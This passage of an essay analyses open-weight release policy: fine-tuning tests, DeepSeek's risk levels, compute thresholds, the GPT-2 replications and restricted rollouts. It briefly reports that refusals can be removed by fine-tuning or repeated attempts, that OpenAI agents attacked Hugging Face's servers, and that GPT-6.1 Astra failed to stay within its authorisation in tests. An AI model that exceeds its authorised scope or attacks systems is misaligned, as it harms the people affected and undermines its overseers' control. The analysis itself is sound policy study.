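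Comparing gpt-oss with the High level tests it against a limit that does not depend on what anyone else has released. The comparison with other open models measures marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with available models and tools. OpenAI reported reassuring results from both comparisons, which made the decision easier than if the results had conflicted.

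The result was less reassuring than its summary, however. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as High in biology as a precaution. The limit was therefore close to what the best systems of the time could do, and "worse than o3" does not show how far below the limit a model was. The experiment also depended on the skill of OpenAI's own team at making a model dangerous. It is strong evidence about attackers with similar methods in 2025, but nobody can withdraw the weights if someone later finds a better method.

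### Leaving the fine-tuning out

Meta's report on CWM, by contrast, leaves out tests of malicious fine-tuning, on the assumption that a potential misuser is not an expert in developing language models. It calls such tests valuable and says Meta intends to explore them in future evaluations.

The assumption is weak for open weights, because only one expert has to alter the model. That person can then publish the altered version, and everyone else can download it as easily as the original. The safety-gap experiments also suggest that the necessary skill is not rare.

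Meta put effort into the rest of the testing. It tried several system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), allowed answers of up to 65,536 tokens, and gave every model ten attempts at each hacking task. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can also try again. A model with a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

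| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of hacking (WMDP) | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Competition puzzles solved, of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Virtual machines compromised, of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Program exploits completed, of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

CWM performed about as well as the three other open models or worse, and the same was true in chemistry and biology. Meta concluded that CWM was within the "moderate" level of its risk policy and that publishing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risks. All four models date from 2025, and Meta first put CWM online in September of that year. The other three were a sensible baseline for that decision but are a poor guide to open models in May 2026.

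The missing fine-tuning affects both sides of the comparison. If fine-tuning helped all four models equally, CWM would still add little. But a model made for programming might gain more from training on hacking tasks than a general one would, and the report provides no evidence either way. Conversely, a developer that fine-tunes its own candidate but tests its rivals as published will probably overestimate how much the candidate adds.

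Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its model Inkling to comply with harmful requests, then tested their weapons-related and hacking abilities to see what the model could do without refusals. The company described the study as eliciting worst-case capabilities, but its published account does not mention training the model to become better at the harmful tasks, which OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the risk from someone who only removes the model's refusals than from someone who has the time to train it on a large set of hacking exercises.

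### A fixed limit or a limit on each increase

Whether a developer publishes a model can depend on what it compares the model with, even when nobody disputes the scores. In a hypothetical ladder, six models score 10%, 14%, 19%, 25%, 32% and 40% on a test of hazardous tasks. The developer releases them in order, and each is the strongest open model when it comes out. Under a marginal rule, the developer may publish a model that scores no more than 10 percentage points above the strongest one already available. A fixed rule allows it to publish any model that scores up to 30%. The next table applies these two possible rules to the ladder.

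| Model | Score | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the first model | Marginal rule | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | – | – | Publish | Publish |
| 2 | 14% | 4 | 4 | Publish | Publish |
| 3 | 19% | 5 | 9 | Publish | Publish |
| 4 | 25% | 6 | 15 | Publish | Publish |
| 5 | 32% | 7 | 22 | Publish | Withhold |
| 6 | 40% | 8 | 30 | Publish | Withhold |

The marginal rule allows every release because no increase from one model to the next reaches the limit, even though the increases grow and the last model scores four times as high as the first. OpenAI's argument had the same weakness because it relied on the small gain in credibility between the two largest GPT-2 models.

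A defender of the marginal rule can reply that a release causes only the harm it adds. If a model that scores 32% is already free to download, withholding another with the same score and abilities protects nobody and deprives researchers and companies of a useful model. Counting the full 32% against the second developer would mean blaming it for harm that would have happened anyway.

Comparing a new model with those already public is a good argument about a single release when other developers have set the baseline. It does not work for the whole ladder, because each release raises the baseline. When the developer compares its fifth model with a public model that scores 25%, that model is public only because the developer published it. The developer caused all five increases, which add up to 30 points.

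Responsibility is harder to assign when several developers are involved. Suppose two companies take turns releasing the models in this ladder, and each uses the other's latest model as its baseline. Both can truthfully claim that none of their releases added more than 8 points, even though the total is 30.

A developer could repair the marginal rule by holding the baseline constant for a period or by leaving its own models out of it. If the baseline stays at 10%, a limit of 10 points allows the second and third models but stops the fourth, which is 15 points above the baseline. The developer must then decide when the baseline may rise. If it rises whenever a competitor publishes something stronger, two companies taking turns can still publish every model on the ladder.

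A fixed limit is hard to choose because a score of 30% on a test means little until someone has linked it to real harm. A model might be almost useless for a project with many steps at 25% and quite useful at 40%, but the developer could not tell from the test alone where in that range the danger starts. A fixed limit can also become outdated. If a competitor publishes a model that scores 45%, withholding one that scores 32% deprives legitimate users of it and protects almost nobody.

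The two rules work better together than as alternatives. A developer can use the fixed limit to identify which models are dangerous enough to need a special justification. For a model above the limit, the developer can then consider whether withholding it would still prevent harm, using a baseline that excludes the developer's own releases. This protects less well than a limit without exceptions, since one reckless competitor can raise the baseline for everyone. But a developer that ignored available models entirely would sometimes withhold models for no benefit, and would probably abandon its limit after doing so a few times.

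### How measurement error changes the result

The rules above treat the scores as exact. Suppose the test has 200 tasks and the fourth model gets 25% of them right. The standard error is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 200), or about 3.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from 19% to 31%. If the limit is 30%, the model's measured score is below it, but the upper end of the interval is above it.

The marginal rule needs even more data, because the difference between two models includes the error of both. The second model in the ladder scored 4 points more than the first. With 200 tasks for each, the interval for this difference runs from about −2 to 10.4 points, so a cautious developer could not rule out an increase above the limit of 10 even at the first step. Giving both models the same tasks and comparing them task by task usually reduces the error. Using more tasks also helps, but expert-written tests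 of dangerous abilities are expensive.

Real tests can be smaller than this. CWM solved 10 of 40 competition puzzles, and the 95% interval for that score runs from about 14% to 40%. It solved one fewer than gpt-oss-120b, but if the two results are treated as independent samples, its true success rate could be up to 17 points higher than gpt-oss-120b's. Meta's conclusion has more support than this one comparison, because CWM did not lead on any of the cyber tests. Still, several small tests with similar gaps in coverage are weaker evidence than one large test.

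A developer that looks only for a statistically significant increase will find it easier to publish when it has less data, which gives it an incentive to test less. It could instead ask whether the upper end of the confidence interval would be acceptable, which would make a release harder to justify after a small test.

These calculations cover only the error from testing on a limited number of tasks. They leave out poor prompting, the model holding back undetected, and better fine-tuning methods, each of which would mean the candidate is more capable than measured. A safety margin that covers only the statistical error is therefore probably too narrow.

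### Inkling: the smaller model came second and often did better

Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026 and Inkling-Small on 30 July. The model cards show why the decision to publish Inkling-Small still needed careful consideration, even though a much larger model from the same family was already public. The figures in the table come from Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), and higher scores are better.

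| | Inkling | Inkling-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 975B | 276B |
| Active parameters | 41B | 12B |
| Memory for the compressed version | 600 GB | 180 GB |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 77.6% | 80.2% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.2% | 89.5% |
| Research physics (CritPt) | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Recall of facts (SimpleQA Verified) | 43.9% | 20.6% |
| Safe handling of adversarial prompts (FORTRESS) | 78.0% | 71.6% |

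Inkling-Small did better than Inkling at programming and science but much worse at recalling facts. It was also somewhat less reliable when people tried to draw out harmful answers. It is easier to run, since its compressed version fits on one high-end data-centre processor, while Inkling needs at least four.

The pattern could matter for hazardous abilities too. Thinking Machines suggests that dangerous biological knowledge depends heavily on specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, that a model learns from particular documents. A model that recalls fewer facts may therefore be less help to someone planning a biological attack. Hacking depends more on writing and debugging code, where the smaller model was slightly ahead. This remains a guess because neither model card includes separate scores for dangerous tasks, but it is a good reason to test each size in each risk area.

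OpenAI's worst-case study concentrated on gpt-oss-120b because a smaller model in the same family would normally be less capable. Focusing on the larger model is usually reasonable, but for Inkling it could have led a reviewer to approve the wrong model for release.

Thinking Machines assessed both models in three ways. Its internal tests covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, practical tasks in those areas, direct requests for harmful content, and misuse involving text, images and sound in 17 languages. The results were in line with other open-weight models. Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling:

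- Scale AI looked for violations of Thinking Machines' rules for the model.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for example about self-harm.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out abilities related to weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested.

The outside testers found no ability that would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and they did not find the safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. Versions fine-tuned for compliance gave no new help with weapons or hacking. Thinking Machines concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

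This is mainly a marginal argument, though the company did not rely on capability alone. It said that finding a model does not extend the most dangerous capabilities is important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its suitability for fine-tuning or its accessibility could make existing dangers easier to exploit. This usefully corrects the marginal rule, because a model that scores no higher than its rivals can still make the same ability available to more people.

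The company did not publish a limit that would have stopped a release. It acknowledged that it had not yet settled what evidence justifies each step towards open weights, and it promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions. It also accepted that the balance would change as its models approached the frontier. When it assessed Inkling-Small, its baseline of available open-weight models included its own Inkling. Leaving Inkling out would probably not have changed the decision, because other developers had already published stronger models.

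### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing the weights of its strongest models, put limits of this kind in writing on 3 December 2026. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It assigns a model a separate level in each area, so the same model could be at the lowest level in biology and the highest in cyberattacks.

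| Level | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | DeepSeek carries out a red-line analysis, reduces the risks and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | The same committee must approve, and the red-line analysis must show a sufficient, documented safety margin |

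The technology site IT之家 adds that DeepSeek must consider releasing an L2 model in stages. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the policy has five red lines across the four areas. A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek does not intend to cross. The red lines follow a framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory and define the risk by the setting in which people use the model, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible.

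The lower boundaries compare a model with those that already exist, while the red lines are meant to be fixed limits. For the invented ladder, suppose the strongest open model from anyone else scores 20%, the frontier is at 35%, and DeepSeek's red line corresponds to 30%. The first three models are at L1, and the developer can publish them after routine checks. The 25% and 32% models are at L2, but only the 25% model passes the red-line analysis. The 40% model is at L3 and also fails.

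This avoids the main weakness of the simple marginal rule. An L1 model is by definition weaker than something already public, so publishing it can't raise the baseline. Any model that would raise the baseline has to go through the red-line analysis, however small the increase.

Competitors' releases can still weaken the system. Suppose another company publishes a model that scores 35%. DeepSeek's 32% model then falls to L1 and needs no red-line analysis, even though it is above the red line. The L1 check might miss differences between the two models in cost, ease of fine-tuning or the particular tasks they can do, so withholding DeepSeek's model might still help, though a defender of the system would say it no longer does. The top boundary also moves. If the best hosted models improve quickly, a model at L3 in January could be at L2 in June without having become any safer.

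The result also depends on the test. On the competition puzzles in Meta's report, CWM solved one fewer puzzle than the strongest open model tested. If Meta had used DeepSeek's levels and that test alone, solving one more puzzle would have moved CWM from L1 to L2. A developer can make the result less arbitrary by treating a score just below a boundary as if it were above it.

In the last of the six steps, choosing the channel, DeepSeek assesses open weights and its hosted services separately. A model unsuitable for download may still be acceptable as a hosted service. Every candidate for open weights must undergo tests in all four areas without the hosted service's safeguards.

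*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's policy separates ability from tendency, so a model that can deceive people is treated differently from one that is also inclined to. This distinction makes sense for a hosted model but is less reassuring for a downloaded one, because a user can change its tendencies by fine-tuning.

*DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, use a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. Removing the ability would be the most attractive option, since the developer could keep most of the model's value. Alibaba and Tencent have also said they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models before publishing weights. Thinking Machines cites early evidence that filtering documents about weapons out of the training text lowers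 scores on harmful tasks and leaves other abilities intact. But it treats this as an open question, because a model that reasons well might work out the missing information. Hacking ability also seems hard to remove without damaging programming ability, since the two share so much.

Outsiders would have difficulty checking whether DeepSeek follows its policy, because the documentation of the safety margin is internal. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* says the ethics committee has at least seven members from the company's management and teams, including product and legal staff, and that outside experts attend only when invited. The policy's status is also unclear. 观察者网, which worked from copies that users had saved, reported that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, a day after publication.

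### The missing size in Llama 2

A developer may withhold a model for reasons other than its capability. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 with 7 billion, 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. It had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version and included its results in the accompanying paper, but it held back the weights. Meta said it had not had time for sufficient red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

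Neither rule for limiting capability would have stopped the release of the 34B model. The 70B model was more capable, so any fixed limit that allowed it would normally have allowed the 34B model too. For the same reason, the marginal increase in capability was roughly zero. Under DeepSeek's levels, the 34B model would have been at L1.

In Meta's paper, human raters judged the chat models' responses to about 2,000 adversarial prompts, and the 34B model gave unsafe answers noticeably more often than the other three sizes. This may point to another problem with the model, though Meta did not say that this was why it delayed the release. The result might also have come from one unlucky round of fine-tuning, since the paper compares one finished chat model per size.

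The 34B chat model's weak refusals made no difference to a determined misuser, who could download the 70B base model, which had no safety training at all. Withholding the 34B model might have protected ordinary users of products built on it, because many small companies deploy a chat model without changing it. Its size also matters for access. The best graphics cards that home users could buy in 2023 had 24 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for the 34B model's weights when compressed to four bits per parameter (about 17 gigabytes) but not for the 70B model's (about 35).

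Meta's decision therefore makes sense as a quality check on a finished product, but not as a limit on dangerous capability. Any release rule needs both, and even DeepSeek's L1 models must first pass an ordinary safety assessment. The protection lasted only five weeks, until Meta published Code Llama, a set of programming models built from Llama 2 that included a 34B size. Meta never released the general 34B chat model.

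### Compute thresholds in law

Regulators need a rule they can apply before anyone has tested a model, and two laws base theirs on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the category of models with systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, including adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Developers that publish weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not if their model is in this category.

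A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose such a risk despite the compute used to train it. The Commission can also put a model below the compute threshold into the category on other evidence, such as its abilities or number of users.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new model when they release it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Neither law forbids developers to publish a model's weights just because the model is above the compute threshold, or limits how capable a model may be.

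The Inkling family lies on both sides of the European line. Inkling's 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens give about 1.11 × 10²⁵ operations, 11% above the line. The number of tokens used for Inkling-Small does not appear on its model card, but with 12 billion active parameters and the same 45 trillion tokens, the result would be:

6 × 12 billion × 45 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴

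Inkling-Small would have needed about 139 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ operations in this first round of training, three times as many as Inkling used. Unless Inkling-Small's later training was exceptionally large, only Inkling is above that threshold. Yet Inkling-Small scored higher on programming, graduate-level science and research physics, and more people can afford to run it. Both models are far below the California threshold, which is about nine times Inkling's operation count.

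Inkling is also very close to the European threshold. If Thinking Machines had trained it on 40 trillion tokens instead of 45, the estimate would have been 9.8 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold, and the model would have been almost as capable. Any numerical threshold has borderline cases, but here the formula is itself an approximation, and its error could decide which side a model falls on.

Compute is a poor measure of risk for other reasons too. The compute count for a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Two models trained with the same compute can differ in hazardous knowledge because one developer filtered its training text and the other didn't. The count is also the same whether a model stays on a monitored server or anyone can download and fine-tune it.

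Training compute is still useful as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, a regulator can check it against hardware records, and a model cannot lower it by refusing to answer. Capability tests have none of these advantages. Compute works reasonably well for deciding which developers have to run those tests, which is mostly how the two laws use it, but it would be a bad basis for declaring every model below the threshold safe.

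A compute threshold is fixed, so a series of small increases cannot raise it the way it can raise the limit under the marginal rule. But like a limit on parameters, it allows more capable models as training methods improve. To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, a regulator would have to keep lowering it.

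## What waiting between releases achieves

Delaying a model's release by a few months can give the people at risk time to prepare, let the developer gather evidence from how people use a smaller model, and give outsiders time to test the unreleased one, but the delay alone achieves none of these.

### What a pause needs in order to work

People can prepare only if they know what is coming and have the means to act. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, calls the months before open-weight models catch up with the best hosted ones "preparation time". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) proposes that defenders who can use the strongest hosted models act before attackers can download similar ones.

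Defenders who find a weakness must also get the repair to users. Software makers sometimes publish the code of a security fix before they ship the update, and anyone who compares the new code with the old can work out what was wrong. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 per release. Defenders who use their months of warning to write fixes they cannot deliver quickly may therefore also help attackers.

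OpenAI hoped the delay in releasing GPT-2 would also give the public time to become more suspicious of what they read. Unlike installing an update, a change of habit has no clear end, so it is hard to know when a developer has waited long enough for one.

Evidence from a smaller model is useful only if the next model is similar, people have had time to build things, and harmful use is visible. Solaiman and colleagues list good uses of GPT-2 that OpenAI saw, including grammar correction at Grammarly, a document editor from Hugging Face that suggested text, poetry, games and medical question-answering. They took this variety as a sign that the larger sizes would bring further benefits. But people advertise useful products and hide misuse, so watching how a model is used tends to favour release.

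The gaps between the GPT-2 releases were also short compared with the time it takes to set up a spam or disinformation operation. If someone had begun setting one up on the day of the August release, it might not have been running when OpenAI published the largest model eleven weeks later.

Outside testers need access to the unreleased model, enough time, and a developer who can still change its plans in response to their findings. OpenAI gave its partners the weights, a secure interface for generating text from the larger models, or both. Testers who have only an interface can choose their own prompts but can't fine-tune the model, and the Middlebury study depended on fine-tuning.

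All three benefits matter more for open weights than for a hosted service, because a developer cannot recall published weights or rely on the model's refusals. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for a model whose refusals someone has removed.

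Because a release can't be undone, there is good reason to wait while useful evidence is still arriving. That does not justify waiting indefinitely, since legitimate users miss out on some benefit every month and the delay protects nobody once an equally capable model is public.

### Two attempts to copy GPT-2

While OpenAI was withholding its largest model, other people tried to build their own. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019). He had never worked with this kind of model. Google gave him free use of its processors, and he spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. By June 2019 he had published a model slightly larger than OpenAI's second size, and he said he would publish the 1.5-billion-parameter version on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

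After talking to other researchers, including some at OpenAI, Leahy kept the model private. He still stood by most of his original arguments about GPT-2, but they had persuaded him that the field needed a habit of respecting safety concerns before anyone built something truly dangerous.

His model also turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. In the *Addendum* to his posts, Leahy reported a score of 109.47 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 8.63 for GPT-2 (lower is better). He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and blamed the gap on differences in his training settings. He had missed the gap at first because of mistakes in his evaluation, such as letting training and test text mix. He doubted that the model was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest, though he thought someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

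Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, had more success. They published a full-size copy of GPT-2 in August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released its third model and more than two months before it released its fourth. They adapted Grover's code and collected their own training text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The copy's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most of the test texts. Google again provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000.

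In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that if two students with no experience of language modelling could build a copy of GPT-2, a great many other people could too. They also repeated the Grover team's argument that large models are the best tool for countering machine-written text. The first argument is stronger, but it doesn't cover people who lacked the skill or computing power to build a copy themselves. They could not use one until somebody published it, and nobody had done so before August.

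OpenAI withheld the full-size model for almost nine months, but the public had an alternative of that size after about six, in late August. From then on, waiting gave OpenAI time to finish its research but did little to keep such a model from anyone. The Decoder quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who doubted that the staged release had been particularly useful "because the work is very easily replicable", but thought it might still be useful as a precedent for later projects.

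Huyen was right about organisations with money and experienced staff, but "very easily" is slightly overstated, since Leahy had the hardware and OpenAI's published description and still produced a far worse model. A developer that hears of several replications, as OpenAI did, should find out how good the copies are before deciding that waiting is pointless.

The precedent did not catch on for some years. According to The Decoder, developers instead settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it.

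### What a GPT-2 costs now

Training a model of GPT-2's quality has become very cheap. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the original cost at about $43,000 (32 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour). In January 2026 Karpathy's own training program beat GPT-2's score on CORE, a combined measure of 22 tests, after 3.04 hours on one machine with eight processors, at a cost of about $73. By early March a contributor had cut the time to 2.02 hours. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, reports 1.65 hours by 14 March, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly price.

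These figures leave out the researchers' time and all the experiments that led to the fast version. CORE does not measure how coherently a model writes long articles, which was OpenAI's main concern in 2019. But even if the true cost were ten times higher, a spammer could afford it.

Karpathy calculates that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 every year. If that rate also applied to a model that costs $10 million to train today, someone could train its equivalent for $100,000 in five years:

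ln(100) / ln(2.5) ≈ 5.0

The rate comes from one small model, so it is only a rough guide to larger models. Few people would have to wait that long, because another company will probably publish a comparable model much sooner.

### How far open models are behind

Several organisations now estimate how long it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones, whose weights are private.

| Measurement | Area | Delay |
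|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of models from January to September 2025 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 months |

Nearly all of these delays are shorter than the nine months OpenAI took to release all of GPT-2. If a company released one of the strongest models of 2026 in several sizes over nine months, an open model of similar ability would probably be available before the last size came out. The table does not show a clear trend. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed since 2025, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap in general ability as slightly wider. The two organisations' figures for cyberattacks come from different tests, so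 the difference between July and October does not show that the gap has started to grow again.

AISI's July figures come from tests of two models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on attacks against simulated computer networks. An attack on the main network takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on the short tasks and one almost seven months old on the network. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models when it was new. DeepSeek's delay on the network was therefore longer than the headline range of 4 to 7 months suggests, though AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because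 it has fewer networks than short tasks.

These delays show how long ago a closed model first reached the level that open models have now. They don't predict how long open models will need to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index of general ability. GLM-5.2 scored 51, about the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. In Epoch AI's May data, the average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. AISI likewise warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

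The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that interval is below the score of GPT-5, from August 2025, and the top is above that of GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. The errors for different models are probably related, so the ranking is more reliable than the interval suggests, but the estimated delay for one model could easily be off by months.

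The way testers run the models also affects the results. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Epoch AI's index and a similar US government comparison use simple standard set-ups for programming tasks, without the more elaborate tools that developers train their models to use. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models either, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Defenders may therefore have less time than the average.

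Models with similar scores can also differ in price. One long attempt at AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The DeepSeek model got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. Hardware still limits access, because most people cannot run the largest open models at home. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

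The developer of the strongest open model needs to know how soon another company will publish open weights of the same quality, which matters more to it than the delay behind closed models. These measurements don't cover that, but they do help in judging how much a staged release would achieve. DeepSeek's policy requires it to consider staged release for models that are stronger than any other open model but weaker than the best closed ones. By the time DeepSeek finishes such a model, defenders may already have had months to prepare using hosted models of similar ability, so an additional pause would achieve less.

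### How much "no misuse seen" proves

Before its last GPT-2 release, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice any misuse.

Suppose that m campaigns of misuse would be expected during a pause, that they occur independently, and that an observer notices each with probability q. The number noticed then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with a mean of m × q. The chance of noticing none is:

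P(none noticed) = e^(−m × q)

| Expected campaigns | Chance of noticing each | Chance of noticing none |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 96% |
| 2 | 20% | 67% |
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 20% | 14% |

If two misuse campaigns are expected and an observer has a 20% chance of noticing each, the observer will see nothing about two times out of three. Suppose a developer first thinks it equally likely that nobody will misuse the model and that two campaigns should be expected. Seeing nothing should lower its probability of misuse only from 50% to 0.67 / (1 + 0.67), or about 40%.

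The same formula shows how much misuse could go unnoticed. The chance of noticing nothing stays above 5% until m × q reaches about 3. If the observer notices one campaign in five, noticing none is therefore compatible with up to about 15 expected campaigns.

Some groups are more likely to be noticed than others. Solaiman and colleagues concluded from the quiet on public forums that the threat from less skilled people was less immediate than they had thought. A state-backed group's chance of being noticed may be closer to the 2% row, where silence is almost no evidence against misuse.

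The formula also assumes that misuse occurs at a steady rate, which is doubtful. Solaiman and colleagues expected someone to eventually build an easy-to-use public tool for producing synthetic text in bulk. They compared it to an app for making fake videos and to a program that let unskilled people take part in attacks on websites. They considered the threat substantial but could not say when it would arrive. If most misuse starts only after such a tool exists, several months with little misuse beforehand are weak evidence of how much will follow.

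Size ladders add a further difficulty because a larger model may attract misuse that a smaller one did not. In November 2019 OpenAI wrote that text generators were more likely to be misused as their output became more reliable and coherent, which may well be true. People may leave the 774-million-parameter model alone because its articles need too much correction, then misuse the next size because its articles need less. The absence of misuse of the smaller model would then be misleading evidence about the larger one.

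Seeing misuse is much more informative than not seeing it, because a single confirmed case can show that a threat is real. Hosted services make such cases easier to find. CBS News reports that Anthropic detected people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because it runs the models itself.

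### Widening access to one model

In April 2026 Anthropic began a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview by limiting who could use the model, instead of releasing a smaller version first. It offered the model only for defensive security work. Eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined as partners, and more than 40 others received access to check important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

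Anthropic gave more specific evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2. According to The Decoder, the company reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test using Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. These are Anthropic's own figures, but AISI also measured an unusually large jump in the model's hacking ability.

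This arrangement gave defenders more than the smaller models and text samples that most researchers had during the GPT-2 process. Organisations with access to Mythos could use its dangerous ability to look for flaws in their own software. But the benefit went first to the organisations Anthropic had selected, and a small company whose software nobody checked gained little from the wait.

Anthropic also planned to introduce new safeguards with a weaker model, a forthcoming Opus, and improve them there before making Mythos-class models widely available. Developers can learn from such a trial how people try to get around a filter and how often it blocks harmless requests. They learn less about the damage a stronger model could do if the filter failed, because the weaker model cannot do as much.

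The wider release came in June, about two months after Mythos Preview was announced. Mint described Claude Fable 5 as an update to the Mythos model with broad restrictions. When a user raises a sensitive subject such as biological weapons or computer security, the service passes the conversation to an earlier, less capable Claude model. This lets Anthropic withhold its stronger model from those conversations. It could not do this with open weights, because users could remove the part that redirects them.

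Restrictions of this kind can also hinder defenders. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated an attack on its servers by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts to analyze the attackers' code because they misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. In the same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a joint letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and asked governments not to ban open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

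The Hugging Face case is good evidence that filters can fail the people they should help. It does not settle whether everyone should have the weights, because a company could instead give known defenders a less restricted hosted model. Anthropic had announced a programme to verify security professionals for this purpose. But verification only helps in an emergency if it was done beforehand, and small organisations are the least likely to have arranged it.

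OpenAI followed a faster version of the same approach in September 2026. In its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, it limited the model to selected organisations at first and promised paying ChatGPT users and software developers access within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. A few days is enough to find faults in a service but far too short for defenders to repair much software, so most of the protection has to come from the refusals and OpenAI's control over access.

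Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (Hale, 2026). Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model, so releasing Sol, the cheaper one, and holding back Astra, the more capable one, may not be a step on a size ladder. Sol's low price does not prove that it is small, since it could also cost less because it does less computation per answer or because OpenAI accepts a smaller profit on it. Even if Sol is smaller, its behavior in use may not be much of a guide to Astra's. A tendency to exceed instructions can come from post-training as well as size, so Sol could behave well because OpenAI trained it differently.
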